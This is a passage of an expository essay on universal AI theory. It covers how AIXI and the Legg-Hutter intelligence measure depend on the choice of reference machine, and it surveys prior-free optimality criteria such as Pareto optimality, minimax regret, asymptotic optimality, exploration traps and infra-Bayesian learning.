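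An intelligence score is relative to humans in a more direct sense, because the examiner supplies the weights and the agent may have quite different ones. Unless some machine is neutral between all reasoners, human examiners who pick one because they find it natural are measuring how well an agent does in environments that humans consider simple. Alien examiners using another machine could rank the same two agents in the opposite order without making a mistake.

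## Whether any description language is neutral

AIXI's dependence on its reference machine would matter much less if there were a good reason to prefer one machine over the others. The dogmatic machine looks contrived, and if "contrived" had a precise meaning, any reasoner could reject that machine on the same grounds, whatever language the reasoner started with. Researchers have tried to define the term in several ways.

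### Machines that imitate one another at random

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) starts with an example about a string of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, Nice, the shortest program for the string almost certainly has about a million bits, so the string's probability is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A contrived machine, Bad, prints the string when its input is a single 0. If the input begins with 1, Bad runs the rest as Nice would. Bad is universal because it can run every program for Nice with one extra bit, but it gives the string a probability of more than one half.

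The two machines can compute the same things, but Nice is much easier to imitate. Bad needs one extra bit to imitate Nice, while Nice needs about a million to imitate Bad, because it has to receive the whole string. Müller proposes that unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general, so a machine that receives random instructions should seldom end up imitating one.

He models this as a random walk. Once a machine has read some bits, it treats the rest of its input differently, so in effect it has become another machine. For example, Bad becomes Nice when it reads a 1. The walk starts at some universal machine, and a coin toss determines each bit, skipping any bit that would lead to a machine that isn't universal. If Nice turned into Bad once in a thousand steps and Bad always turned straight back, the walk would spend 1,000 times as long at Nice as at Bad. If these long-run shares of time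 exist, they form a stationary distribution, which would measure how natural each machine is. One could then average a string's probability over all machines, weighted by these shares, without having to choose a single machine.

Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. He constructs a chain of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, in which $M_i$ reads the next $i$ bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. Every machine in the chain is universal, because a run of zeros always leads out. But the chance of leaving is 1/2 at $M_1$, 1/4 at $M_2$ and 1/8 at $M_3$, and it keeps halving. The chance of never leaving is

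$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-i}\right) \approx 0.289 ,$$

so more than a quarter of the walks that enter at $M_1$ never come back. It follows that the long-run share of every machine is zero, including Nice.

Another of his proofs helps explain why the method fails. Suppose we rename the outputs of every machine using a fixed, computable, one-to-one scheme. The renamed machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so a stationary distribution would have to give a string and its new name the same probability. Since different renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, infinitely many strings would share one probability. If that probability were positive, the total would be infinite, and if it were zero, every string would have probability zero.

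The walk does settle down when it is restricted to some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one fixed machine whenever a certain codeword appears in its input. But somebody has to choose the codeword and the fixed machine, and a 2-bit codeword gives the fixed machine at least a quarter of the total weight. Renaming the outputs of any set that works also produces another set that works, so no set stands out as the natural one.

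Müller argues, but does not prove, that all attempts to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. To measure the complexity of a physical thing, someone must first write its state down as a string. For a box of gas, one person may list the particles' positions and then their velocities, and another may do the reverse. The two strings can have different complexities, and nothing about the gas favours one over the other.

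Whether a renaming seems perverse depends on the machine used to judge it. Changing the order of two lists may seem harmless, while exchanging a row of zeros for a million particular coin tosses may seem perverse, because on a machine without the renaming the zeros have a short program and the coin tosses have a long one. On a machine whose outputs have already undergone the renaming, the reverse is true. Excluding complicated renamings therefore requires a measure of complication, which is what the method was supposed to provide.

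### Short translators

A less ambitious test takes an ordinary machine $U$ as given and accepts another machine only if $U$ can imitate it with a short translator. Leike and Hutter trace this idea to a 2005 book by Hutter, and they consider a stricter version that also demands a short translator in the other direction. Leike gives upper bounds on the translators for the machines he used in his proofs:

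| Machine | Extra bits for $U$ to run its programs | Extra bits for it to run $U$'s programs |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference machine for $m$ cycles | $K(U)+K(m)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic machine for policy $\pi$ and threshold $\varepsilon$ | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$ | $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up |
| Machine that looks for contradictions in arithmetic | $K(U)+K(\text{arithmetic})$ | 0 |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ imitate itself, and each entry in the middle column leaves out a constant.

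The test rules out machines with a lot of information built in. Bad fails it, and so does an indifference machine for a million cycles, which needs a million extra bits to run an ordinary program. But a dogmatic machine can pass if its policy and threshold are simple, because its translators are then short. "Always press left" takes only a few instructions to describe, and a threshold of 1/1024 adds 10 bits in the right-hand column. So a machine that is dogmatic about pressing left forever is close to the ordinary machine in both directions. The machine that looks for contradictions doesn't even need a translator to run $U$'s programs, although it stops AIXItl from acting.

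A limit low enough to exclude these machines would also exclude many harmless ones, because even a translator between two everyday programming languages is longer than a few bits.

The choice of $U$ is a bigger problem. Leike and Hutter object that the test merely moves the choice to the reference machine used as the standard. This is clearest in the stricter version, which treats the two machines alike, so that if Bad fails with Nice as the standard, Nice also fails with Bad as the standard. The test can show which machines are close to one another, but it gives no reason to prefer one group.

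### The smallest machine

Choosing the reference machine by size might seem more neutral. One could pick the universal Turing machine with the fewest parts, or list all Turing machines by number of states, then by number of transitions, then alphabetically, and treat a machine's place in the list as its complexity. Either rule would exclude Bad, which has a million bits of data built in.

However, "fewest parts" has no single meaning. A designer can give a Turing machine fewer internal states by allowing it more tape symbols, or the reverse. One known universal machine has 15 states and 2 symbols, and another has 2 states and 18 symbols, so which has fewer parts depends on whether states or symbols are counted. The ordered list has a similar problem, because many machines have the same number of states and transitions, and the alphabetical rule that separates them depends only on notation.

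It is also unclear why the competition should be limited to Turing machines. The lambda calculus, which computes by substituting expressions into one another, is equally powerful, and so are some cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the state of their neighbours. Neither has states and transitions in Turing's sense, and the smallest universal system of each kind orders environments differently. Turing machines have a very short definition, but its length depends on the mathematics that people have developed. Alan Turing arrived at it in 1936 by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. Perhaps every civilisation would find his machines simple, but nobody has shown this, and their origin gives some reason to doubt it.

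We could avoid relying on human taste by taking the reference machine from physics, using either the laws of our universe or the smallest computer they permit. Aliens would live under the same laws, so this choice wouldn't be human-relative. But it would still build in an assumption about which world the agent inhabits, whereas the theory is meant for agents that could be in any computable world. Nobody can write this machine down yet either, because nobody knows the final laws of physics.

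No description language can give every other language a short description, because the weights in a universal prior sum to at most 1. A language whose shortest programs imitate other languages has less weight left for programs that do anything else.

### Symmetric machines

Legg and Veness accept that no canonical machine exists. When they built a practical test from the Legg-Hutter measure, they chose a simple programming language as the reference machine and added one fairness requirement. The first bit of every program determines whether the signs of all its rewards, which range from −100 to +100, are reversed. For every environment that favours random play, an equally likely one penalises it by the same amount, so an agent that acts at random scores 0, equivalent to one half on a scale from 0 to 1. In Legg and Hutter's original version, the random agent instead comes last among agents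 that aren't trying to do badly.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, worked out the theory behind this. They define the dual of an environment $\mu$, written $\overline{\mu}$, as the same environment with every reward $r$ replaced by $-r$. The dual of an agent $\pi$, written $\overline{\pi}$, acts as $\pi$ would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. A machine is symmetric if $K(\mu) = K(\overline{\mu})$ for every computable environment. They prove that on such a machine

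$$\Upsilon(\overline{\pi}) = -\Upsilon(\pi) .$$

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual. Its score therefore equals minus itself, which is possible only if the score is 0.

The slot machine Lefty shows how the cancellation works. Lefty pays 1 for pressing left, and its dual charges 1. Suppose each machine has a 3-bit program and so a weight of 0.125, with $\gamma = 0.9$ as before. Always pressing left scores $0.125 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. An agent that presses left first and switches only if the machine charges it has a value of 1 in Lefty and −0.1 in the dual, so it scores $0.125 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.1125$. The dual of this agent stops pressing left in Lefty after one reward but keeps pressing left in the dual machine forever, so it scores −0.1125.

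Alexander and Hutter consider the symmetry requirement natural, though not an absolute law, because reinforcement learning could just as well have used negative numbers for good outcomes. A program on a symmetric machine has to specify which convention it follows, so neither is the default. They offer the requirement as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question about what properties a good reference machine should have.

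Symmetry removes only this bias. Alexander and Hutter prove that, under a mild condition on how inputs are encoded, adding the extra bit makes any machine symmetric, so the requirement doesn't single out a machine. If Lefty's shortest program had 2 bits and Righty's had 4 on the old machine, and their duals had no shorter programs, the lengths are 3 and 5 on the new one, and Lefty still has four times Righty's weight.

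An agent can also remain dogmatic when the machine is symmetric. Imagine an environment that gives a reward of 0.1 per cycle for following some routine and −1 forever after any departure. Its dual gives −0.1 per cycle for the same routine and 1 forever after a departure. A symmetric machine can give both environments very short programs. At first, the possible penalty and the possible reward for departing balance, but a single reward of 0.1 rules out the dual, and the agent then has no possible reward from it to offset the penalty.

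Stricter symmetries are possible. Alexander and Hutter include an exercise in which the reader modifies a machine so that relabelling the actions never changes an environment's complexity. On that machine Lefty and Righty have equal weight, which seems right for an agent that knows nothing about either button. But this relabelling stays fixed for the agent's whole life. If we also demand equal treatment for relabellings that change from one cycle to the next, we get the indifference prior, which treats all actions equally but makes learning useless. The milder symmetry is better only if buttons tend to keep their functions, which is an assumption about the world.

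Legg and Veness also tested how much the choice of machine matters in practice. They sampled random programs, usually 10,000 per test, in BF, a language with eight instructions, and ran agents in the resulting environments. Over runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order, from random play, through several simple learners, to MC-AIXI, a runnable approximation of AIXI. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of observation and reward.

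This is some evidence that scores are stable across machines similar to an ordinary one, but it is limited because, as Legg and Veness acknowledge, all the variants were small changes to one language. They expect larger changes to matter. A machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour agents that handle lists well, while one resembling Prolog would favour agents good at logical rules.

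### Occam's razor as an instruction

In *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World* (2014), Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter stopped looking for a neutral machine. What counts as simple depends on the machine, so if Occam's razor is the claim that simple hypotheses tend to be true, it can't be correct on every machine. They propose reading it instead as an instruction to find a machine on which the razor works, meaning one on which the actual environment and good policies for it have short programs.

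The method learns such a machine by repeating two steps. The agent looks for programs that do well on its current machine, then changes the machine to make programs of that kind shorter. Suppose many successful programs contain the same 50-bit routine. If the new machine has a 5-bit name for it, every program that uses the routine once becomes 45 bits shorter, which multiplies its weight by about 35 trillion. People do something similar when they invent a word or a mathematical symbol for an idea they use often.

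On this view the best description language depends on the agent's environment and on what counts as success there, so an octopus and a human would rightly end up with different ones. This seems to explain how real reasoners come to find things simple better than any search for a canonical machine does. But the agent must still begin with some machine, and a bad one can keep it from collecting the data that would lead it to a better one. For example, an agent that begins with a dogmatic prior would see its routine succeed and give that routine an even shorter description.

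In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg challenges the link between short programs and truth more directly. Solomonoff's predictor favours simple hypotheses and converges on the truth in every computable world, but he argues that this convergence does not justify favouring simplicity. He shows that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a set of positive weights over the computable hypotheses. The predictor converges because the true hypothesis has some positive weight, however small. The proof does not depend on that hypothesis being simple, so a predictor that began by favouring the complicated polynomial for 2, 4, 6, 8 would have the same guarantee.

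The predictor assumes that a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg argues that this assumption, which he calls effectiveness, is the real content of Solomonoff's theory, and that the supposed preference for simplicity is a way of expressing it. The assumption is the same for every universal machine, so on this account the choice of machine affects only the order of the hypotheses, not which ones are possible.

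Defenders of Occam's razor can point out that the order of hypotheses isn't completely arbitrary. Because the weights have a finite sum, only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight above any given positive level. Every universal prior must therefore give very low weights to nearly all hypotheses with long programs, whichever machine is used to measure length. This constrains the infinite tail of the list, but it doesn't determine the order of any finite set of hypotheses, and a reasoner only ever has to compare finitely many.

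### Measuring against human priors

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that because no standard is neutral, we should openly adopt a human one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has met before.

Chollet argues that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in rules or large amounts of training data. A comparison is fair only if the systems start with similar knowledge. When one of them is a person, the test should rely on knowledge that all people have and that the designer can also give to a machine. His list of such knowledge comes from developmental psychology and covers objects and how they move, agents with goals, counting, and basic geometry.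 His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Chollet also denies that human intelligence is universal. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one. The two tasks take about equally long to state, so program length alone would not predict this difference. Legg and Veness describe an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that supports him. In small artificial environments with randomly chosen connections between states, people did no better than a simple learning program. Legg and Veness suspect that such random structure suits algorithms better than humans. A measure that gave these environments a large weight would make people look unintelligent.

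Chollet supports his case with the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. The theorems don't apply to the Legg-Hutter measure because it gives environments unequal weights. The theorems show that a measure of general ability has to favour some problems over others, but not that it has to favour the ones humans find natural.

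A defender of the Legg-Hutter measure can also adopt much of Chollet's proposal by picking a reference machine on which objects, counting and geometry have short programs. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that the likely environments resemble real ones. Alexander and Hutter add that dependence on the machine could be useful, since an examiner who wanted to measure chess ability could use a machine on which chess problems have short programs. The two measures would still differ, because the Legg-Hutter score counts the reward an agent earns, however much knowledge its designers built in, while Chollet's discounts success that comes from built-in knowledge or long practice.

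His list of priors is a scientific hypothesis about what infants know, and later research may revise it. A puzzle designer may also unknowingly rely on human habits that are not on the list. Still, critics can inspect a written list and argue about its items, while the assumptions in a choice of programming language are much harder to see.

Chollet deliberately made his measure relative to humans so that it could compare machines with people, and it is well suited to that purpose. It can't establish what behaviour would be best for every possible reasoner, and he doesn't claim that it can. It may still be useful beyond humans, because some of the knowledge on his list reflects the world as well as the human mind. For example, any animal that moves among solid objects has reason to expect them to persist when it looks away.

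## Optimality criteria that need no prior

AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior, and nobody has found a description language neutral enough to settle that prior for every reasoner. An optimality criterion that used no prior would avoid this problem. Some policies, but not all, would have to meet it. It would also have to work for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, because in a known environment the best policy is the one with the highest value there. The known candidates compare policies across a class of environments, usually all the computable ones, without weighting the environments.

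### Pareto optimality

Economists call an allocation of goods Pareto optimal if no other allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. In 2002, Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, applied the idea to policies, with environments taking the place of people. A policy $\pi$ is Pareto optimal in a class $\mathcal{M}$ if no other policy $\tilde\pi$ satisfies

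$$V_\nu^{\tilde\pi} \ge V_\nu^{\pi}\ \text{ for every } \nu\in\mathcal{M} \quad\text{and}\quad V_\rho^{\tilde\pi} > V_\rho^{\pi}\ \text{ for at least one } \rho\in\mathcal{M}.$$

In a small class, this criterion can rule out some policies. For example, in the slot machines Lefty and Righty, without the lock-in and with $\gamma = 0.9$, "always left" has value 1 in Lefty and 0 in Righty, while "left first, switch if unpaid" has values 1 and 0.9. "Always left" fails because the switching policy is as good on one machine and better on the other, and "always right" fails for the same reason. The two switching policies both pass, because each is better than the other on one machine.

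Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any class of environments and any weights on them. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some would have a higher weighted average, but AIXI has the highest by definition. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary for an optimal agent but not sufficient.

It turned out to be no condition at all. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose that some policy $\pi$ is not, so that a rival $\tilde\pi$ is at least as good in every environment and better in one. The two policies can't always act alike, so there is a history that both can produce and after which $\pi$ takes some action $a$ while $\tilde\pi$ takes another. Now consider an environment that returns the percepts of that history whatever the agent does. If the agent's next action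 is $a$, the environment pays a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it pays 0 forever. Both policies earn the same until they part in cycle $k$. After that $\pi$ earns everything and $\tilde\pi$ nothing, so

$$V_\mu^{\pi}-V_\mu^{\tilde\pi}=\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}>0,\qquad \Gamma_k=\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}\gamma_t .$$

The rival is worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is at least as good in every environment. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program has to store only a finite history and one action.

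Leike and Hutter call such an environment a "buddy" of the policy it favours. "Always left" and "left first, switch if unpaid" first differ after one unpaid press. The buddy of "always left" pays nothing in the first cycle, then 1 forever if the agent presses left again and 0 forever if it changes to right. There "always left" has value 0.9 and the switching policy has value 0. A policy that waits for two unpaid presses before switching does as well as "always left" in Lefty and in this buddy, and better in Righty. But it does worse than "always left" in another buddy, and for every rival policy the class of all computable environments contains a buddy in which "always left" does better.

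Pareto optimality fails as a criterion because a single environment, however far-fetched, can prevent one policy from dominating another. Discounting the buddy environments requires deciding how much each environment counts. Hutter's stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, weights environments by a prior and requires that no rival policy's weighted gains exceed its weighted losses. Leike shows that the policies that meet this requirement are exactly those with the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence, so the stricter criterion is selective only because it reintroduces the prior.

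### Worst cases

Ranking policies by their lowest value in any environment works on Lefty and Righty, where it favours the switching policies over the fixed ones. But the class of all computable environments includes hell, where the reward is always 0, so every policy has value 0. Since values can't be negative, 0 is every policy's lowest value, and all policies tie.

Hell says nothing about the quality of a policy, since no policy could do better there. Regret leaves it out of the comparison. The regret of $\pi$ in $\nu$ is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that environment:

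$$R_\nu(\pi) = V_\nu^{*}-V_\nu^{\pi},\qquad V_\nu^{*}=\sup_{\tilde\pi}V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}.$$

Every policy has regret 0 in hell, so a reasoner who minimises the largest possible regret ignores hell and focuses on environments where the choice of policy matters.

Suppose that one of two buttons leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever, and the other leads to hell, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it presses left with probability $p$, its regret is $1-p$ if left leads to heaven and $p$ if left leads to hell. The larger of these is smallest at $p = 1/2$, so the criterion recommends tossing a coin, with a regret of 1/2 in both environments. The recommendation doesn't depend on how likely each environment is, so it would be the same for an agent with strong evidence for the left button, as long as the other environment remained possible.

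The advice becomes stranger in a larger class. Imagine an environment with a secret sequence of lefts and rights, which pays 1 as long as the agent's presses match the sequence and 0 forever after the first mismatch. For every policy there is a sequence that gives it at most an even chance of a match in each cycle. The agent then receives the reward of cycle $t$ with a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. At $\gamma = 0.95$ its value is at most

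$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 0.05\times 0.95^{\,t-1}\times 2^{-t}\approx 0.048,$$

while somebody who knew the sequence would have value 1. The regret is therefore about 0.952 or more. (A long finite sequence followed by free rewards is computable and comes as close to this figure as one likes.)

An agent that tosses a coin in every cycle has exactly this regret, and no environment with two actions gives it higher regret, because its first $t$ actions match those of the best policy with probability $2^{-t}$. A policy that favours one button while every press so far has been rewarded has a higher maximum regret, because some secret sequence requires the other button. The policy that minimises the largest regret must therefore toss a coin for the next press even if the left button has been rewarded a thousand times in a row. The criterion needs no prior and distinguishes between policies, but an agent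 that satisfies it cannot learn from unbroken success.

### Doing well in the long run

Those criteria judge an agent from its first cycle, when it knows nothing. A more lenient criterion would ask only that it end up acting well. Hutter's 2002 paper calls a policy self-optimising in a class if, in every environment of the class, its average reward per cycle approaches that of the best policy for that environment. With $S_\nu^\pi(m)$ for the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in the first $m$ cycles, and $S_\nu^*(m)$ for the highest possible total, the condition is

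$$\frac{1}{m}\bigl(S_\nu^{*}(m)-S_\nu^{\pi}(m)\bigr)\to 0\quad\text{as } m\to\infty,\ \text{for every }\nu\in\mathcal{M}.$$

Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, then so is the policy that maximises value in a mixture over that class, for any positive weights. The maximising policy has the highest weighted average reward, so its weighted average shortfall can't exceed the self-optimising policy's, which shrinks to zero. Since no shortfall is negative and every weight is positive, the maximising policy's shortfall must shrink to zero in each environment.

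Where the theorem applies, the prior eventually stops mattering, but this can take a long time. In an environment of weight $w_\nu$, the proof limits the shortfall to $1/w_\nu$ times the other policy's weighted average shortfall. If the weight is one in a million, that factor is a million.

The two-button example shows why the theorem doesn't cover AIXI. The first press fixes the agent's average reward at 1 or 0 forever, and no policy gets 1 in both environments. So no class that contains both environments has a self-optimising policy, and the class of all computable environments contains both.

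Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, weakened the demand by forgiving the past. They compare the agent only with what the best policy could still achieve from the agent's present position. If $h_{<t}$ is the history before cycle $t$, a policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

$$V_\mu^{*}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

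It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first $n$ cycles goes to zero as $n$ grows. Such an agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of cycles they take up goes to zero. An agent that pressed the wrong button and landed in hell satisfies both versions, because no action there would earn more reward. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is unavoidable wherever mistakes can be permanent.

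Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. He showed that AIXI can permanently stop exploring, whatever its prior.

Lattimore and Hutter also argued that no policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. In their example, a button marked "up" always pays 1/2 and one marked "down" pays 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of down presses. At $\gamma = 0.95$, even six in a row is too many, because the agent's value at the start of the run is at most $0.5\times0.95^6\approx 0.37$, well short of 0.5. So after some cycle $T$ the policy never presses down six times in a row. A second environment is identical up to $T$, but from then on the sixth consecutive "down" and every further one pay 1. The policy never reaches these payments, so it acts the same way and receives the same rewards in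 both environments. After $T$, its value in the second is at most 1/2, while pressing down from then on would be worth $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$.

Leike points out that this proof covers only deterministic policies. When a deterministic agent is about to start a long experiment, its value is low because the experiment is certain. A random policy can make an experiment so unlikely in each cycle that it hardly lowers the expected value, and still experiment infinitely often. For example, an event that has probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$, independently of other cycles, becomes ever less likely but still happens infinitely often, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced such an agent, called Inq, which achieves strong asymptotic optimality if the discount is geometric or similar. Leike and Hutter had listed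 this as impossible in 2015.

No computable deterministic policy satisfies even the weak version, because one can build a computable environment that predicts the policy's next action and rewards only a different one. The average gap also can't shrink to zero if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, as it does with a discount of $1/t^2$. An agent of age 1,000 then has to experiment for about 1,000 cycles to find out what lies within its horizon, and an agent of age one million for about a million, so experiments take up a fixed share of its life. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for deterministic policies with a discount of $1/(t(t+1))$. This discount is close to the one that appealed to Legg and Hutter because of how far ahead people plan.

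### Agents that keep exploring

Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly asymptotically optimal agent for deterministic environments with geometric discounting. The agent acts on the first environment in a fixed list of all computable environments that agrees with its history. In cycle $n$ it also starts, with probability $1/n$, a burst of random actions about $\log n$ cycles long. On average these bursts take up about a hundred of the first million cycles, but they keep recurring and getting longer, so they eventually outlast any fixed horizon and expose any serious error in the agent's model. The order of the list affects the agent's early behaviour, much as a prior would, but not whether it converges.

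BayesExp, which Lattimore developed in his doctoral thesis, decides more carefully when to explore. It has a prior and usually maximises expected value, like AIXI. But whenever it expects an experiment to change its beliefs by more than a threshold, it runs the experiment it expects to be most informative. The threshold falls over time. If the prior's uncertainty is finite, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so the experiments become rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for every universal prior, provided that its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

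*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter, 2016) proves a similar result for Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly picked environment at a time. The expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. Leike gives an intuition for deterministic environments. If the agent picks an environment that predicts too much reward, the actual rewards fall short and that environment loses weight. An environment that predicts too little may keep its weight for a while, but it loses weight when the agent picks a better one and receives more reward than the first predicted. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps picking good candidates.

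These agents still have priors, but their guarantees hold for any prior that gives every environment in the class a positive weight. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a bad policy forever, but it only delays these agents. Asymptotic optimality therefore rules out some policies, can be achieved, and does not depend on the prior. Leike concludes that these agents satisfy objective guarantees that AIXI does not.

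### Exploring until something breaks

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a drawback of this guarantee. The paper first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything repeatedly.

Suppose a red lever is repeatedly within reach, and the agent pulls it exactly three times ever. Another computable environment is identical to the real one, except that the fourth pull leads to heaven. The agent never pulls the lever a fourth time, so it has the same experiences in both. But in the other environment it keeps passing up an action with the highest possible value, so the gap between its value and the optimal value never closes, and the agent isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any other number of pulls. Cohen and colleagues extend it from single actions to any computable course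 of action, followed for any number of cycles. A strongly optimal agent follows every such course infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, while a weakly optimal agent does so in situations that take up a lasting share of its time.

Suppose that in one of these situations some course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent will try it again and again. Its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. So, with probability 1, either the agent destroys itself or it runs out of opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. In a world like ours, an agent would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer find a way to harm itself. They note that psychiatric hospitals know how even a pen can be used for self-harm.

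The paper leaves "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. Otherwise the agent might find a heaven and have no reason to keep exploring. But Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if a heaven is within reach, so the conclusion applies to them without this assumption.

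AIXI avoids this fate because it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has two buttons and a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$. One button always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of 1/2 that it never pays at all. In the first cycle the chance that it already pays is 1/4, and trying it is worth it, with an expected value of 0.5875 against 0.5 for never trying. If the agent presses it in cycle 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

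$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455,$$

so the agent gives up. An asymptotically optimal agent may not give up. One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. By the standard of asymptotic optimality he was failing, and he is alive because of it.

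As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. When it expects to learn enough from an experiment, it lets the mentor choose the actions, and otherwise it maximises expected value. If its horizon stays bounded, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with permanent mistakes, it did better than the asymptotically optimal agents and better than its own weak mentor. A guarantee of eventually doing at least as well as a mentor is much more modest than one of acting as well as possible, and its value depends on the mentor. The standard is relative to a human if the mentor is a person, but the mentor could also be another animal.

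### Worlds without traps

A trap is a part of the environment that the agent can enter but not leave. Traps cause most of the problems described so far. They rule out self-optimising policies and make curiosity dangerous. Many researchers avoid traps by restricting the class of environments.

In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if some policy gets from every state to every other state with probability 1, so an agent can try any action and still recover. Hutter showed that self-optimising policies exist for this class, so by his theorem the policy that maximises value in a mixture over the class is self-optimising too. If rewards are discounted, the horizon must also keep growing. Leike explains that exploring a given process to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of cycles, which become a negligible part of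 the horizon as it grows.

Under the similar assumption that the agent can always recover from its mistakes, Thompson sampling's total regret grows more slowly than the number of cycles, so its average loss per cycle goes to zero, even counting from the first cycle.

More precise guarantees are possible when the class of environments is finite. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, studies agents that always act on the most favourable hypothesis they haven't yet ruled out. In a class of ten deterministic environments, such an agent's hypothesis can be proved wrong at most nine times before only the true one is left. The paper limits the number of cycles in which the agent does noticeably worse than it could, which is a stronger result than eventual improvement. The guarantee again covers only what the agent can still achieve from its current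 position, so an optimistic agent may well fall into a trap.

Learning can be slow even in an environment without traps. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, gives the example of a game in which the agent enters a password in binary digits. The correct password opens a state that gives a reward of 1 per cycle, and a wrong one returns the agent to the start. The rules are short and no mistake is permanent, but a 40-digit password has about a trillion possibilities, and the agent can find the right one only by trying them. Knowing that the environment is ergodic doesn't help an agent that lives for a million cycles, because it has time to try only a tiny fraction of the passwords.

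Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption that the world has no traps with the common assumption that measurement errors follow a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on the bell curve often does only slightly worse when real errors have a different shape, but one that relies on a world without traps can fail completely in a world that has them, because its design did not have to account for catastrophes.

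### Infra-Bayesian learning

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism revives worst-case reasoning in a form that avoids the tie caused by hell. It starts from a different weakness of the standard theory. An agent is usually much smaller than its world, so it can't represent the true environment in full, and theorems that assume its hypotheses include that environment may not apply to it.

An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for every percept. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in the simplest case, a set of environments, so it can specify part of the world and leave the rest open. One such hypothesis might be that the left button gives a reward with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the right button does so with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and both probabilities may change from cycle to cycle for reasons the agent can't model.

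The agent judges a policy by its value in the worst environment in the set. Under this hypothesis, always pressing left guarantees an average of 0.6 per cycle, always pressing right guarantees 0.3, and tossing a coin guarantees 0.45. A policy's regret is the best guarantee minus its own, so the coin has a regret of 0.15 and pressing left has none. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis in its class is true, and it learns successfully if its regret becomes negligible for each of them. If the real environment belongs to one of the sets, the agent eventually gets about as much reward as that set guarantees. It isn't guaranteed the 0.9 that the right button might yield.

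A hypothesis that includes hell guarantees 0 to every policy, so every policy has zero regret under it. Hell therefore no longer spoils the comparison between policies, because the remaining hypotheses still separate good policies from bad ones.

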